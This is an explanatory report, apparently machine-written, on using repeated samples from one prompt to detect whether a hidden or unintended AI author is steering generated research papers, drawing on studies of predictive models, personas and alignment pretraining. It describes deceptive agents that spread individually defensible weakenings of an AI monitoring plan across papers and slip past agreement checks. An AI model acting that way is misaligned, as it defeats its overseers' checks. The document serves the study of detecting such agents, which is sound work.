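# Agreement and coordination across repeated samples as evidence of an unintended author in AI-generated research documents

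## Why ask who is writing a generated research paper?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. It can produce documents of any length by repeatedly adding a small piece of text, chosen partly at random, and people now use such programs to draft whole research papers. Because of this randomness, the same request gives a different paper each time, so someone can repeat it a hundred times and compare the results. One proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, is to use that comparison to detect when the user asks for a paper by a human expert but the model writes as somebody else.

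One program produced every page of the paper, so in the ordinary sense it has no other author. Saying that somebody else wrote it only makes sense under a particular view of what the program is doing.

### Prediction, and what a prompt does to it

Developers make a language model in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the program until it predicts well how web pages, novels, code, forum arguments and other existing documents continue. The result is a base model. In post-training, they shape the base model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests.

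*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating a language model as a predictive model, a system that predicts what text would appear in the world given the text so far. A system trained to predict what a security camera will show receives only images, but to predict them well it needs some internal account of the room, the door and any thief who enters. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which events become text on the internet and then training data. To predict the second half of a letter, the model needs some estimate of who is writing, what they know and what they want. The *simulated author* is the kind of writer whose text the model is in effect predicting.

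On this view, a prompt is evidence. It narrows the range of situations and authors that could have produced the text so far, and the model predicts from what remains. This is called conditioning. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated it with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They first gave the model only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. The model wrote that, regrettably, no single solution exists. When the researchers added "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, naming an alignment research group, the model produced text that claimed to present a full solution but did not contain one. The added words had changed what kind of document this was likely to be, and therefore what kind of author was likely to be writing it.

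A user can condition a model only on text, not on facts. A title page naming a respected soil scientist makes it more probable that a soil scientist wrote the pages that follow, but title pages can be false, and a good predictor accounts for that. The result may therefore be a mixture of authors, that is, several possible writers, each with some probability. A *sample* is one complete document that a user draws from the model in a fresh context, and *resampling* means drawing many samples with the same prompt, model and settings.

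### Why an unusually good paper may come from an AI

People who ask a model for research usually want better research than they could get by other means. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this wish is itself a source of danger. In their chess example, a predictor is told that an exceptionally strong game exists. In 1990, the most likely explanation would be that exceptional humans played it. Given the same description in 2022, the predictor should conclude that a computer almost certainly played the game if it is strong enough, because computers now produce strong games far more often than people do.

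The same reasoning fits in one line of probability theory. Write "AI" and "human" for the two hypotheses about who wrote a paper of a given quality:

$$\frac{P(\text{AI}\mid\text{paper})}{P(\text{human}\mid\text{paper})}=\frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})}\times\frac{P(\text{paper}\mid\text{AI})}{P(\text{paper}\mid\text{human})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if an AI wrote the paper than if a human did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs write one research paper in a thousand. If AIs and humans produce ordinary papers equally often, the ratio for an ordinary paper is 1, and the odds stay at about a thousand to one in favour of a human. For a paper so good that a human manages it once in a hundred thousand attempts and an AI once in a hundred, the ratio is 1,000 and the odds are about even. Over time, the first fraction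 on the right rises as more AI-written text enters the training data, and the second rises as AI systems improve.

An AI author is not necessarily malign. To show why it might be, Hubinger and colleagues consider an extreme request, a complete solution to alignment appearing within a year. Ordinary research is very unlikely to produce such a document. It is also unlikely that a deceptive AI wrote it to manipulate its readers, but a predictor has to compare the two probabilities. Suppose the model gives probability *q* to a malign superintelligence already existing, and such a system could fake whatever the user chooses to condition on. If honest means would produce the document with probability *r*, then it comes from the malign system with probability of roughly *q*/(*q* + *r*). With *q* at one in ten thousand and *r* at one in a million, that is 99%. When *r* is lower than *q*, the model's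 output is therefore mostly a prediction of what the malign AI would write.

This matters as long as the model can represent the possibility of a malign AI, even if the model isn't superintelligent and its training data contains no real malign AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher trying to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, whose advice nobody should take, however ordinary the researcher's abilities.

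The height of the floor depends on disputable assumptions. The formula assumes that the malign system knows in advance what users will ask for and matches it perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues concede that this is not fully true and that the error is in the user's favour. They also allow that a model could account for a surprisingly good paper by predicting a world in which human research happened to be further along. The argument implies that a more extraordinary request makes a non-human author more likely, but it gives no usable number for any real model.

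There is little direct evidence from that period. Hubinger and colleagues gave another version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI" and had it always choose the most probable continuation. It produced a bland article about jobs and society that ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." They inferred that by the end of the text the model assigned most of its probability to an AI author, but they also reported three caveats that weaken much of this evidence. OpenAI had already post-trained the model, which could have made it more likely to call itself an AI. When they asked about authorship at the start of the article instead, the model answered "Sophia". When they later repeated the run with the same prompt and setting, they got different text.

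The world that a model has to predict has changed since then. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an internal model, which had tried about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly a tenth of them. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that the release included a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line. Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. A few years ago, a document opening with a correct proof of that conjecture would have pointed to a brilliant human. The chess comparison for 2022 now applies to parts of mathematics.

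Authorship in real papers has become a matter of degree. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), on a problem about spanning trees in networks, discloses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm and a hardness result; the human authors simplified both and wrote the manuscript. In *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the researchers say they developed the ideas behind two theorems in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra. A model trained on papers like these learns that a paper can list human authors and still contain an AI's ideas. Most such cases are harmless. The worry is about an *unintended agent*, a goal-directed author other than the human researcher the user asked for.

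### An AI character as the author

Three different things could be the unintended author, and each would leave different traces. The argument about good papers leads most directly to an AI character, in which case the model predicts that some AI wrote the document and writes as that AI would. How bad this is depends on what the predicted AI is like, and a model's idea of AIs can come only from what it has read.

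Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much it matters what a model reads about AI. They trained four versions of a small model (6.9 billion parameters) that differed only in what their training text said about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI, and unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines, filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other. They then gave the models a prompt along the lines of "You are an AI assistant" and 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI designs its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to its own values. The synthetic documents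 covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so that the researchers could see whether any effect carried over.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
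| Documents on well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples affected the base models far more than bad ones did. The extra stories of misbehaviour had a modest effect on the questions they matched and none on the held-out set. The 14-point drop from filtering suggests that ordinary internet talk about AI makes a model's AI character worse, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as hostile discussion, so the drop cannot be attributed to hostile discussion alone.

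Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs still chose badly only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers tentatively suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target.

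This experiment measured what a model's AI character does once a prompt has called it up by name. It did not measure how often a request for a human expert's paper calls up an AI character anyway, which we would also need to know to tell who is writing a research paper. Hubinger and colleagues had listed this among their open problems, asking when language models predict other AI systems and when they predict themselves.

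### The assistant behind the researcher

People who want a generated paper almost always ask a post-trained model rather than a base model, and this introduces a second possible author. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, all of Anthropic, propose that a model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, or personas, from the people, fictional figures and AI systems in its training text. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly talk with that character. The Assistant is distinct from the program that generates it, much as Hamlet is distinct from the actor who plays him.

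The theory explains some otherwise puzzling results. A model trained to slip security holes into code may go on to express a wish to harm people, although nothing in the training mentioned harming anyone. Marks and colleagues reason that the sort of person who would write such code is malicious, so training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in general. As further support, they cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans.

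If that is right, a post-trained model asked for a paper by a soil scientist may be producing an Assistant that plays a soil scientist, and the Assistant's tastes, caution and aims could show through the role. Marks and colleagues call a related effect "persona leakage", and report signs of it even when the model was not writing in the Assistant's voice. Some leakage may be harmless, such as a fondness for tidy recommendations. The Assistant would count as an unintended agent only where one of its goals leaks through and steers the paper's content.

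The Assistant can also take on traits of the AI characters in the training text. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a half-sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model finished the sentence by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Making paperclips is the stock example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in post-training taught the model to give that answer.

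### Agency outside any character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's agency, and they list competing views on where that agency is located. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcomes.

On the *shoggoth* view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, the program itself has goals, possibly alien ones, and the Assistant is a mask it could take off. On the *operating system* view, the program is a neutral simulation engine, like the laws of physics, and only the characters it simulates have agency. If the operating system view is correct, a search for an unintended author need only consider characters.

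The *router* view falls in between. Each stretch of text comes from an ordinary persona, but post-training has built a simple mechanism for choosing which persona appears, and its choices can serve a goal that no persona holds. Marks and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a developer trains a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model normally simulates Alice, whose knowledge runs through 2025, but when the Olympics come up it switches to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Bob sincerely says he doesn't know, so the user is deceived even though neither character has lied. Marks and colleagues did not test this idea on research papers, but if it extends to them, each paper could have a sincere simulated expert behind it while the selection of experts served some goal. The evidence, if any, would be in which experts appeared across many papers, so even a close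 reading of one paper would not reveal it.

Two further views place human-like agency outside the Assistant. There may be an *actor*, another persona that plays the Assistant and sometimes changes the role to serve its own purposes. Or there may be an *author* or a *narrative*, in which case the model simulates a whole story with the Assistant as one character, and the story is heading toward a bad outcome that the Assistant doesn't intend.

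The main argument for characters being the whole story is that a base model already has the machinery to simulate goal-directed people, and reusing it is an easier way to satisfy post-training than developing new agency from nothing. However, game-playing networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from random starting points without human examples, so training can create agency that does not come from a persona. Marks and colleagues expect more opportunities for this as developers scale up post-training. One observation counts against the strong shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook, writing the notebook's metadata. A base model might do this, but it would be strange behavior for a hidden schemer. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations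 settle much, and say they are unsure which view is right.

### The proposed check

A reader can sometimes spot the wrong author from the text alone. Moshkovitz, trying to follow OpenAI's proof, told Aaronson that the citations were often irrelevant and that the central construction was "some alien craziness". That model had no reason to disguise its authorship, but an agent with aims of its own would have a strong reason to write like the expert it had replaced. A single competent paper with sensible references may then reveal nothing about who wrote it.

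A user also cannot be sure beforehand who the author will be. Hubinger and colleagues discussed several precautions, such as asking only about the near future, describing a world where a disaster has halted chip production, or removing AI-written text from the training data. Each lowers the probability of an AI author without reducing it to zero.

This report examines a check made after the papers are written, which compares many samples drawn from the same prompt. If the model is predicting the human researchers the user asked for, the papers should differ in their methods, conclusions and recommendations roughly as much as papers by independent researchers do. If one agent with settled aims wrote them all, they may agree more than that, or fit together in ways that independent work would not. There appears to be no published trial of the whole procedure on documents with a known hidden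 agent, so its value must be inferred from experiments on its parts.

*Agreement* means that samples resemble one another in claims, methods, recommendations or style, whatever the cause. *Coordination* means that samples fit together because the likely content of the others influenced each one. Suppose a user asks a hundred times for a plan to monitor a company's AI systems. If ninety of the plans recommend the same logging software, that agreement could be innocent, because the software may be the best available or the training data may have mentioned it more than its rivals. Judging the agreement requires a *baseline*, the amount of agreement to expect when no unintended agent is present.

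Now suppose the plans differ. One keeps logs for only a week, another lets the AI systems share a single account, and a third makes the weekly review monthly. Each change is defensible, and together they leave a gap that none would leave alone. Counting shared recommendations would reveal no problem and might even make the papers seem healthily diverse. But if each paper included its change because the others were likely to supply the rest, the papers would be coordinated, which would be far more worrying than ninety recommendations of the same software.

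## What can many samples from one prompt reveal about their author?

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) in a paper with a new random draw. When a user asks for the same paper again in a fresh context, the model starts from only the prompt and makes new draws, so nothing in the second run depends on what the first run produced.

So if the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the prompt and the settings stay fixed, the papers are independent draws from one distribution. The probability of a particular set of papers is the product of their separate probabilities:

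$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid\text{prompt})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid\text{prompt})$$

Papers drawn this way cannot influence one another, so any pattern across them comes from the model's output distribution. If ninety out of a hundred recommend the same logging software, the probability of recommending it is about 0.9 under that distribution, and another hundred papers would show roughly the same thing.

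Human authors don't offer this kind of evidence, because a person who writes a paper twice remembers the first attempt while writing the second. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, whereas a language model can answer the same question repeatedly with no trace of its previous answers.

Independence also limits what a hidden agent could do. Suppose an agent writes monitoring plans like those described earlier and gives each one a randomly chosen change from a set of three that do harm only in combination. Any three plans then contain all three changes only 22% of the time, because no run can see which change the others made. Ten plans contain all three about 95% of the time. The agent can therefore rely on its other samples to supply the missing changes if there are enough of them, but it cannot assign a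 particular change to each sample. If every batch of three plans contained all three changes, information would have to be passing between the runs.

### What breaks independence

The most obvious way for information to pass between runs is through something they share. An assistant may keep a memory of earlier conversations, or a system that works with files may leave notes in a folder that the next run reads. A user may also ask for the second paper in the same conversation as the first, so the model has the first paper in its context when it writes the second.

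Asking for many papers in one reply has the same flaw. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked models for 1,024 random values in a single reply, and some of the sequences repeated every ten values. Ten research plans in one reply might likewise repeat each other, or differ because the model was avoiding what it had already written. Either way, their variety would not show what ten fresh runs would produce.

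Software that stores replies can create false agreement. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (2025) describes how a simple cache saves a reply and returns copies of it when the same prompt is repeated, instead of getting independent answers. A hundred identical papers from a cache would show only that the model wrote that paper once. Fixing the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random draws, can have the same effect.

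Commercial services process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the computer adds up numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that because computers round as they add, the same prompt can give different outputs depending on what else is in the batch. A forum post titled *defeating nondeterminism in llm inference* quotes the original analysis of this effect, which adds that no information leaks from one request to another. Batching therefore adds some noise to each paper but probably provides no way to coordinate the papers.

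Changes over time are a bigger problem. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent the same physics problem to one fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in its average score, and their combined swing covered about 14% of the scoring scale. They suggest that providers may use processing that takes less compute when their servers are busy. Papers sampled over a week may therefore come from several slightly different distributions, and a reader could mistake those differences for evidence of two authors.

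A stable model name doesn't rule this out. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 requests repeatedly to fourteen commercial deployments, asking for deterministic output wherever the service allowed it. One Google model gave the same verdict in all five runs of each request on each day, but its verdict on one or two requests changed overnight under the same model name. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied noticeably more through Anthropic's own service than through Amazon's. Anyone comparing papers should therefore generate them close together in time, through a single service, and mix them with the baseline samples so that any drift affects both sets.

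Samples also stop being comparable when users deliberately vary something other than the random draws. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) separates resampling the output from rewording the prompt and from changing the model's weights. Rewording the prompt may bring in different authors, so the spread across ten wordings doesn't measure the spread within any one wording. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, warns against treating repeated answers pooled across several prompts and models as if they were all independent. Because answers to one prompt all depend on that prompt, a hundred papers on soil erosion can describe the output distribution for that request very precisely and still provide only one example of how the model handles research requests in general.

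### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, imagine a person playing against a chatbot that is supposedly thinking of the object. A human would choose an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the chatbot instead produces each answer to fit its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of possible objects.

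At the end of the game, the person gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names one that fits all its answers. The person then regenerates that reply, and sometimes the chatbot names a completely different object that fits equally well. That could not happen if the chatbot had settled on an object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game for teaching students that a language model is not looking up stored facts.

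For Shanahan and colleagues, the secret object stands for the character the model is playing. Many researchers could have written a given title and abstract, and the model has not committed to one of them. A continuation reads as the work of one possible author, and regenerating it can reveal another. A user who reads only one paper may assume there was only ever one possible author, much as the player would assume there was only ever one possible object if the game ended when the chatbot named a piano.

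The test is better at showing variety than commitment. If the chatbot names two different objects, this shows that the conversation had not settled which one it would name. If it names the same object twenty times in a row, it may have somehow fixed its choice, or the earlier answers may have left only one reasonable candidate. Similarly, every paper may seem to have the same author because the prompt allowed only one.

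Shanahan and colleagues also mention in a footnote that a chatbot could easily be made to commit to an object by having it write the object down, either in a private monologue or in coded form in the visible conversation. Regenerating only the last reply would then return the same object every time, because the note would still be in the context. Starting again from the first question would remove the note and allow a new choice. A model that reasons privately before writing a paper could leave itself similar notes about its aims, so it matters whether a user restarts the whole run or regenerates only the final text.

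### A mixture of authors

A small formula makes this more precise. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, study how well models imitate people in conversation. They treat the text that people write in a given context as a mixture over unseen authors, each with their own beliefs, emotions and goals. To generate a reply, one can imagine first drawing an author who fits the context and then drawing what that author would write. For a research paper with only two groups of possible authors, an unintended agent A and human researchers H, the mixture is:

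$$P(x\mid\text{prompt})=w\,P_A(x)+(1-w)\,P_H(x)$$

Here *w* is the agent's share, the probability that a randomly drawn paper is the agent's work. The human part is a mixture of many researchers with different training and opinions. Kang and colleagues note that two runs from the same short description of a person may produce people whose other traits contradict each other. They don't count this as a model error, because the description fits both people.

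The formula does not require the program to contain a list of authors and pick one before it starts writing. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model represents its possible characters separately. The samples also aren't labeled by author, so if the papers fall into two distinct groups, there may be two authors or one author who is equally drawn to two positions.

Post-training can also change the mixture in a way unrelated to hidden aims. Kang and colleagues argue that it gives a model a single consistent voice, largely regardless of context. A hundred papers by the same Assistant playing a soil scientist would agree with each other more than papers by real soil scientists would, even if *w* were zero.

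### The coordination index

To compare papers, a reader needs a number for how much they agree. Suppose each paper ends with one main conclusion. Out of *n* papers, let $n_j$ reach conclusion *j*. The coordination index is:

$$C=\sum_j\frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The index is the probability that two different papers, picked at random, reach the same conclusion. The first paper reaches conclusion *j* with probability $n_j/n$, and the second then reaches it with probability $(n_j-1)/(n-1)$. Multiplying these two probabilities and summing over all conclusions gives the formula. If ten papers split six, three and one, the index is (30 + 6 + 0)/90, or 0.40.

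Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, use the index to measure how often models make matching choices without communicating, and they credit it to earlier experiments on people by Bardsley and colleagues. They also use a normalised version, which multiplies the index by the number of options and equals 1 when everyone chooses at random with equal probabilities. The normalised version works better for multiple-choice questions than for research papers, which have no fixed list of possible conclusions.

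The index changes in a predictable way when some of the papers come from an agent. Two randomly chosen papers are both the agent's with probability *w*², one of each with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and both human with probability (1 − *w*)². Write *m*(AA), *m*(AH) and *m*(HH) for the probability of a match in each case. The expected index is then:

$$M=w^2\,m(AA)+2w(1-w)\,m(AH)+(1-w)^2\,m(HH)$$

Suppose human researchers would reach five conclusions with equal probability, and the agent always picks the same one of those five. A human paper then matches another human paper or an agent paper with probability 0.2, and two agent papers always match, so *M* = 0.2 + 0.8*w*². Suppose instead that the agent always reaches a sixth conclusion that no human researcher would. An agent paper then never matches a human paper, so *M* = *w*² + 0.2(1 − *w*)².

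| Agent's share of papers | Expected index if the agent picks one of the five human conclusions | Expected index if the agent picks a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.208 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the agent writes every paper, their uniformity reveals it. When it writes one paper in ten and picks a conclusion that human authors also reach, the index rises by only 0.008, because the formula squares the agent's share. Chance typically moves the index by about 0.006 in either direction in a hundred papers by human authors alone, so this rise would not stand out. Drawing thousands of papers would reduce the effect of chance, but the reader would then need to know the human baseline to within a few thousandths.

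An agent with its own distinctive conclusion can make the papers look more diverse. In the last column of the table, the index stays below the human baseline until the agent writes a third of the papers, so a reader looking only for too much agreement would be reassured. But if the agent wrote about ten papers out of a hundred, those ten would reach a conclusion that no human expert would, and someone reading the papers one by one could easily spot that. Too much agreement can therefore reveal a dominant agent, while a rare one shows up, if at all, in individual odd papers.

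A high index doesn't reveal *w* either. An agent with a half share gives 0.40 in the first case, but human researchers with no agent present would give the same value if 60% of them favoured one conclusion and 10% favoured each of the other four. Every conclusion would also have the same share in both situations, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge of how human researchers would have divided.

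### Does taking more samples add to the danger?

If we sample a hundred papers to look for an agent, an agent might have written any of them. Hubinger and colleagues considered this possibility while discussing a different use for many samples. They wanted to get a lot of research out of a model without asking it to predict far into the future, where powerful AIs are more likely to exist. They suggested dividing a research problem into parts and having the model predict the work on each part separately, over a short period.

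They warned against feeding the output of one run into the next, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight, like an unusually good paper, makes an AI author more probable. Separate runs avoid this because each one starts from a situation that is fairly likely on its own. The same reasoning supports using fresh contexts when comparing papers.

Separate runs have their own cost, though. If each has a probability *p* of sampling a deceptive agent, and the runs are independent, then Hubinger and colleagues estimate that a user can take only about 1/*p* of them before expecting to meet one. The probability of at least one agent in *n* runs is:

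$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 0.01, a hundred runs include at least one agent with probability 63%.

The calculation changes if the uncertainty belongs to the user rather than the model. The model's training may have already settled whether a request like this one leads to a deceptive AI, without the user knowing the answer. Then all the papers come from the agent or none do. If the user thinks the bad case has a probability of 1%, the risk of meeting the agent is 1% whether the user samples one paper or a hundred. On average, one paper in a hundred is the agent's, just as when the uncertainty is the model's, but now there is a 1% chance that every paper is the agent's, instead of a few scattered among the human ones.

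Many situations would fall in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's share of the output is one in ten, and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average share is again 1%, but the chance that a hundred papers would include at least one by the agent is almost exactly 10%.

The proposed agreement check therefore works best when repeated sampling is not the source of the risk. If the agent writes either everything or nothing, more samples add no danger, and the coordination index moves from 0.20 to 1. When the agent has a 1% share of every output distribution, more samples do add to the danger, but the index barely moves, from 0.20 to 0.20008 in the first version of the earlier example. In that case, a user has to look for individual papers that stand out.

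Hubinger and colleagues also suggest running each part of a problem several times and taking the majority answer. If the runs are independent and *p* is 0.01, the chance that at least two of three come from an agent is about 0.0003. Over a hundred questions, the chance of an agent majority on at least one is about 3%, compared with a 63% chance of at least one agent in a hundred single runs. They add that this helps only if running the agent is harmless until someone acts on its answer. It would not help if the model predicted that the agent would try to hack the computer it was running on.

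Voting also fails when the agent writes every paper. And when honest researchers disagree, a small group that agrees can decide the result. In the earlier example, an agent that writes one in ten papers raises its chosen conclusion to 28% of papers and leaves the other four at 18% each. No conclusion has a majority, but if the user accepts the most common one, the agent's choice will almost always win when the set of papers is large enough. Majority voting is safest for questions on which competent humans would mostly give the same answer, such as whether a calculation is correct, but they rarely agree that much on recommendations about strategy.

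### Disagreement between authors and within one author

Suppose half the monitoring plans have a log retention period of 30 days and the other half 90. Two camps of researchers, each firmly committed to one figure, may have written them, or a single author with no settled view may have chosen 30 on some runs and 90 on others. A single round of sampling would produce the same mix of plans in both cases.

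A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, separates the two possibilities. For any number *Y* that a paper contains, such as the days of logs to keep, and an author *a*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_a\big(E[Y\mid a]\big)+E_a\big(\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid a)\big)$$

The first term measures how much the authors' average answers differ, and the second measures how much each author's answers vary between attempts. With the two camps, all the variance is between authors, while with one undecided author, it is all within that author. Wang uses the same split on test scores, with exam questions in place of authors, to separate differences in question difficulty from a model's inconsistency on the same question.

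A user can't observe the author of a generated paper directly but can hold part of the paper fixed. The user draws several openings from the prompt, each perhaps a title page and introduction, and then has the model continue each one several times. Continuations of the same opening share whatever it has settled about the author. If some openings always lead to 30 days and others always lead to 90, that suggests two kinds of author. If every opening leads to 30 about half the time, the figure probably doesn't distinguish one author from another.

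With *J* continuations of each opening, the estimates are simple. The average variance among continuations of the same opening, $s_w^2$, estimates the within-author part. The variance of the openings' averages, $s_b^2$, is a little too large as an estimate of the between-author part, because each average still contains some noise from its continuations. Subtracting that noise gives:

$$\hat\sigma_b^2=s_b^2-\frac{s_w^2}{J}$$

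In a hypothetical sample of twenty openings with five continuations each, the variance within openings is 100 (a standard deviation of 10 days), and the variance of the twenty averages is 420. Variation within openings contributes 100/5, or 20, to the variance of the averages, and subtracting it leaves 400 between openings. About 80% of the total variance of 500 is therefore between openings, so the opening strongly predicts the paper's recommended figure.

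Conclusions that aren't numbers allow the same comparison, using the probability of a match. Under ideal conditions, with five possible conclusions, three situations look like this:

| Who is writing | Match between continuations of one opening | Match between papers with different openings |
|---|---|---|
| Five equally likely researchers, each committed to a different conclusion | 1 | 0.2 |
| One author with no settled view | 0.2 | 0.2 |
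| One agent committed to a single conclusion | 1 | 1 |

The last row would be most interesting if the openings varied. An agent imitating human researchers might well give its papers different titles, backgrounds and methods. If the papers still all made the same recommendation, they would be alike only in the part that affects what readers do. They could also all make that recommendation because it is right.

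An opening is an imperfect stand-in for an author. Many authors still fit one that is too short. Kang and colleagues recommend long personal backstories for users who want a model to stay close to one person. But an opening that is too long may already contain the conclusion, and then the continuations will agree whoever is writing. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) makes the related point that longer openings leave a narrower range of plausible continuations. A careful user would try openings of several lengths and measure a recommendation that none of them reveals.

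A document's author may also become fixed at an unexpected point in the text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) substituted other likely tokens at each position in an answer from GPT-3.5, then sampled many continuations from each to see how the final answer would change. On one trivia question, the correct name, Robin Tunney, remained the leading answer until the 34th token, after which almost every continuation gave Mia Sara. In other answers, the turning point was a space or a punctuation mark. The model is old and the experiment studied answers rather than authors, but it suggests that the end of the introduction may be an arbitrary place to divide a paper. Resampling from several points in the paper would show where its recommendation becomes fixed.

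The choice of model also matters. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) sampled five continuations of each story opening in a fixed set at successive stages of training, and found that the continuations varied much less after post-training. Close agreement among continuations may therefore reflect the model's training, regardless of the simulated author.

### Measuring how alike whole papers are

Two papers can reach the same conclusion and have little else in common, so a single coordination index leaves a lot out. One common way to compare whole texts uses an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* measures how closely they line up:

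$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two papers' vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaging it over every pair of papers gives one number for the whole set. Nobody has to decide in advance which parts of the papers to compare, but the number doesn't show which parts were similar. Two papers about soil erosion will score higher than a paper about soil erosion and one about tax law, even if the first two disagree on everything.

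Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the choice of baseline is critical. In their tests, answers to unrelated prompts had a typical similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas scored about 0.7. A score of 0.7 between papers from one prompt might therefore show only that they share a topic and a format.

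Another approach is to sort the papers into distinct answers and ask how many there really are. A simple count treats an answer that appears once the same as one that appears eighty times. The effective number of answers takes their shares into account. If answer *j* has share $p_j$, then:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. Taking the exponential converts the entropy into an effective number of answers, so five equally common answers give exactly 5. In the earlier example, where the agent picks one of the five human conclusions, the effective number falls from 5 to about 4.9 when the agent writes a tenth of the papers and to 3.4 when it writes half. It reaches 1 when the agent writes them all.

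Schaeffer and colleagues recommend reading this number together with the share of the most common answer. Two answers at 50% each give an effective number of 2. One answer at 87% and thirteen others at 1% each give about 2.05, even though most papers in this second set take the same position. The coordination index distinguishes the two sets, since it is 0.50 for the first and about 0.76 for the second.

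All these numbers except the embedding similarity depend on someone deciding which answers count as the same. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model do the sorting from the text alone. Suzuki's results show that measured consistency also depends heavily on the level of detail compared. Over five runs on one day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on only 11 of the 70 requests, which makes it look fairly consistent, but it cited different passages as evidence on 23 of them, and the full wording varied on all 70. For research papers, it is probably most useful to compare the recommendations and the reasons given for them, because that is where an agent could affect the reader's decisions.

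## Do simulated analysts disagree the way human analysts do?

Anyone who draws a hundred papers from one prompt needs to know how much a hundred human experts would have disagreed. The closest evidence comes from many-analyst studies, in which independent teams answer the same question with the same data. The questions are statistical, so these studies are a better guide to papers that analyse data than to papers that recommend a strategy. In 2026 several research groups repeated such studies with language models in place of the human teams, so the two kinds of disagreement can be compared directly.

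### Human teams with the same data

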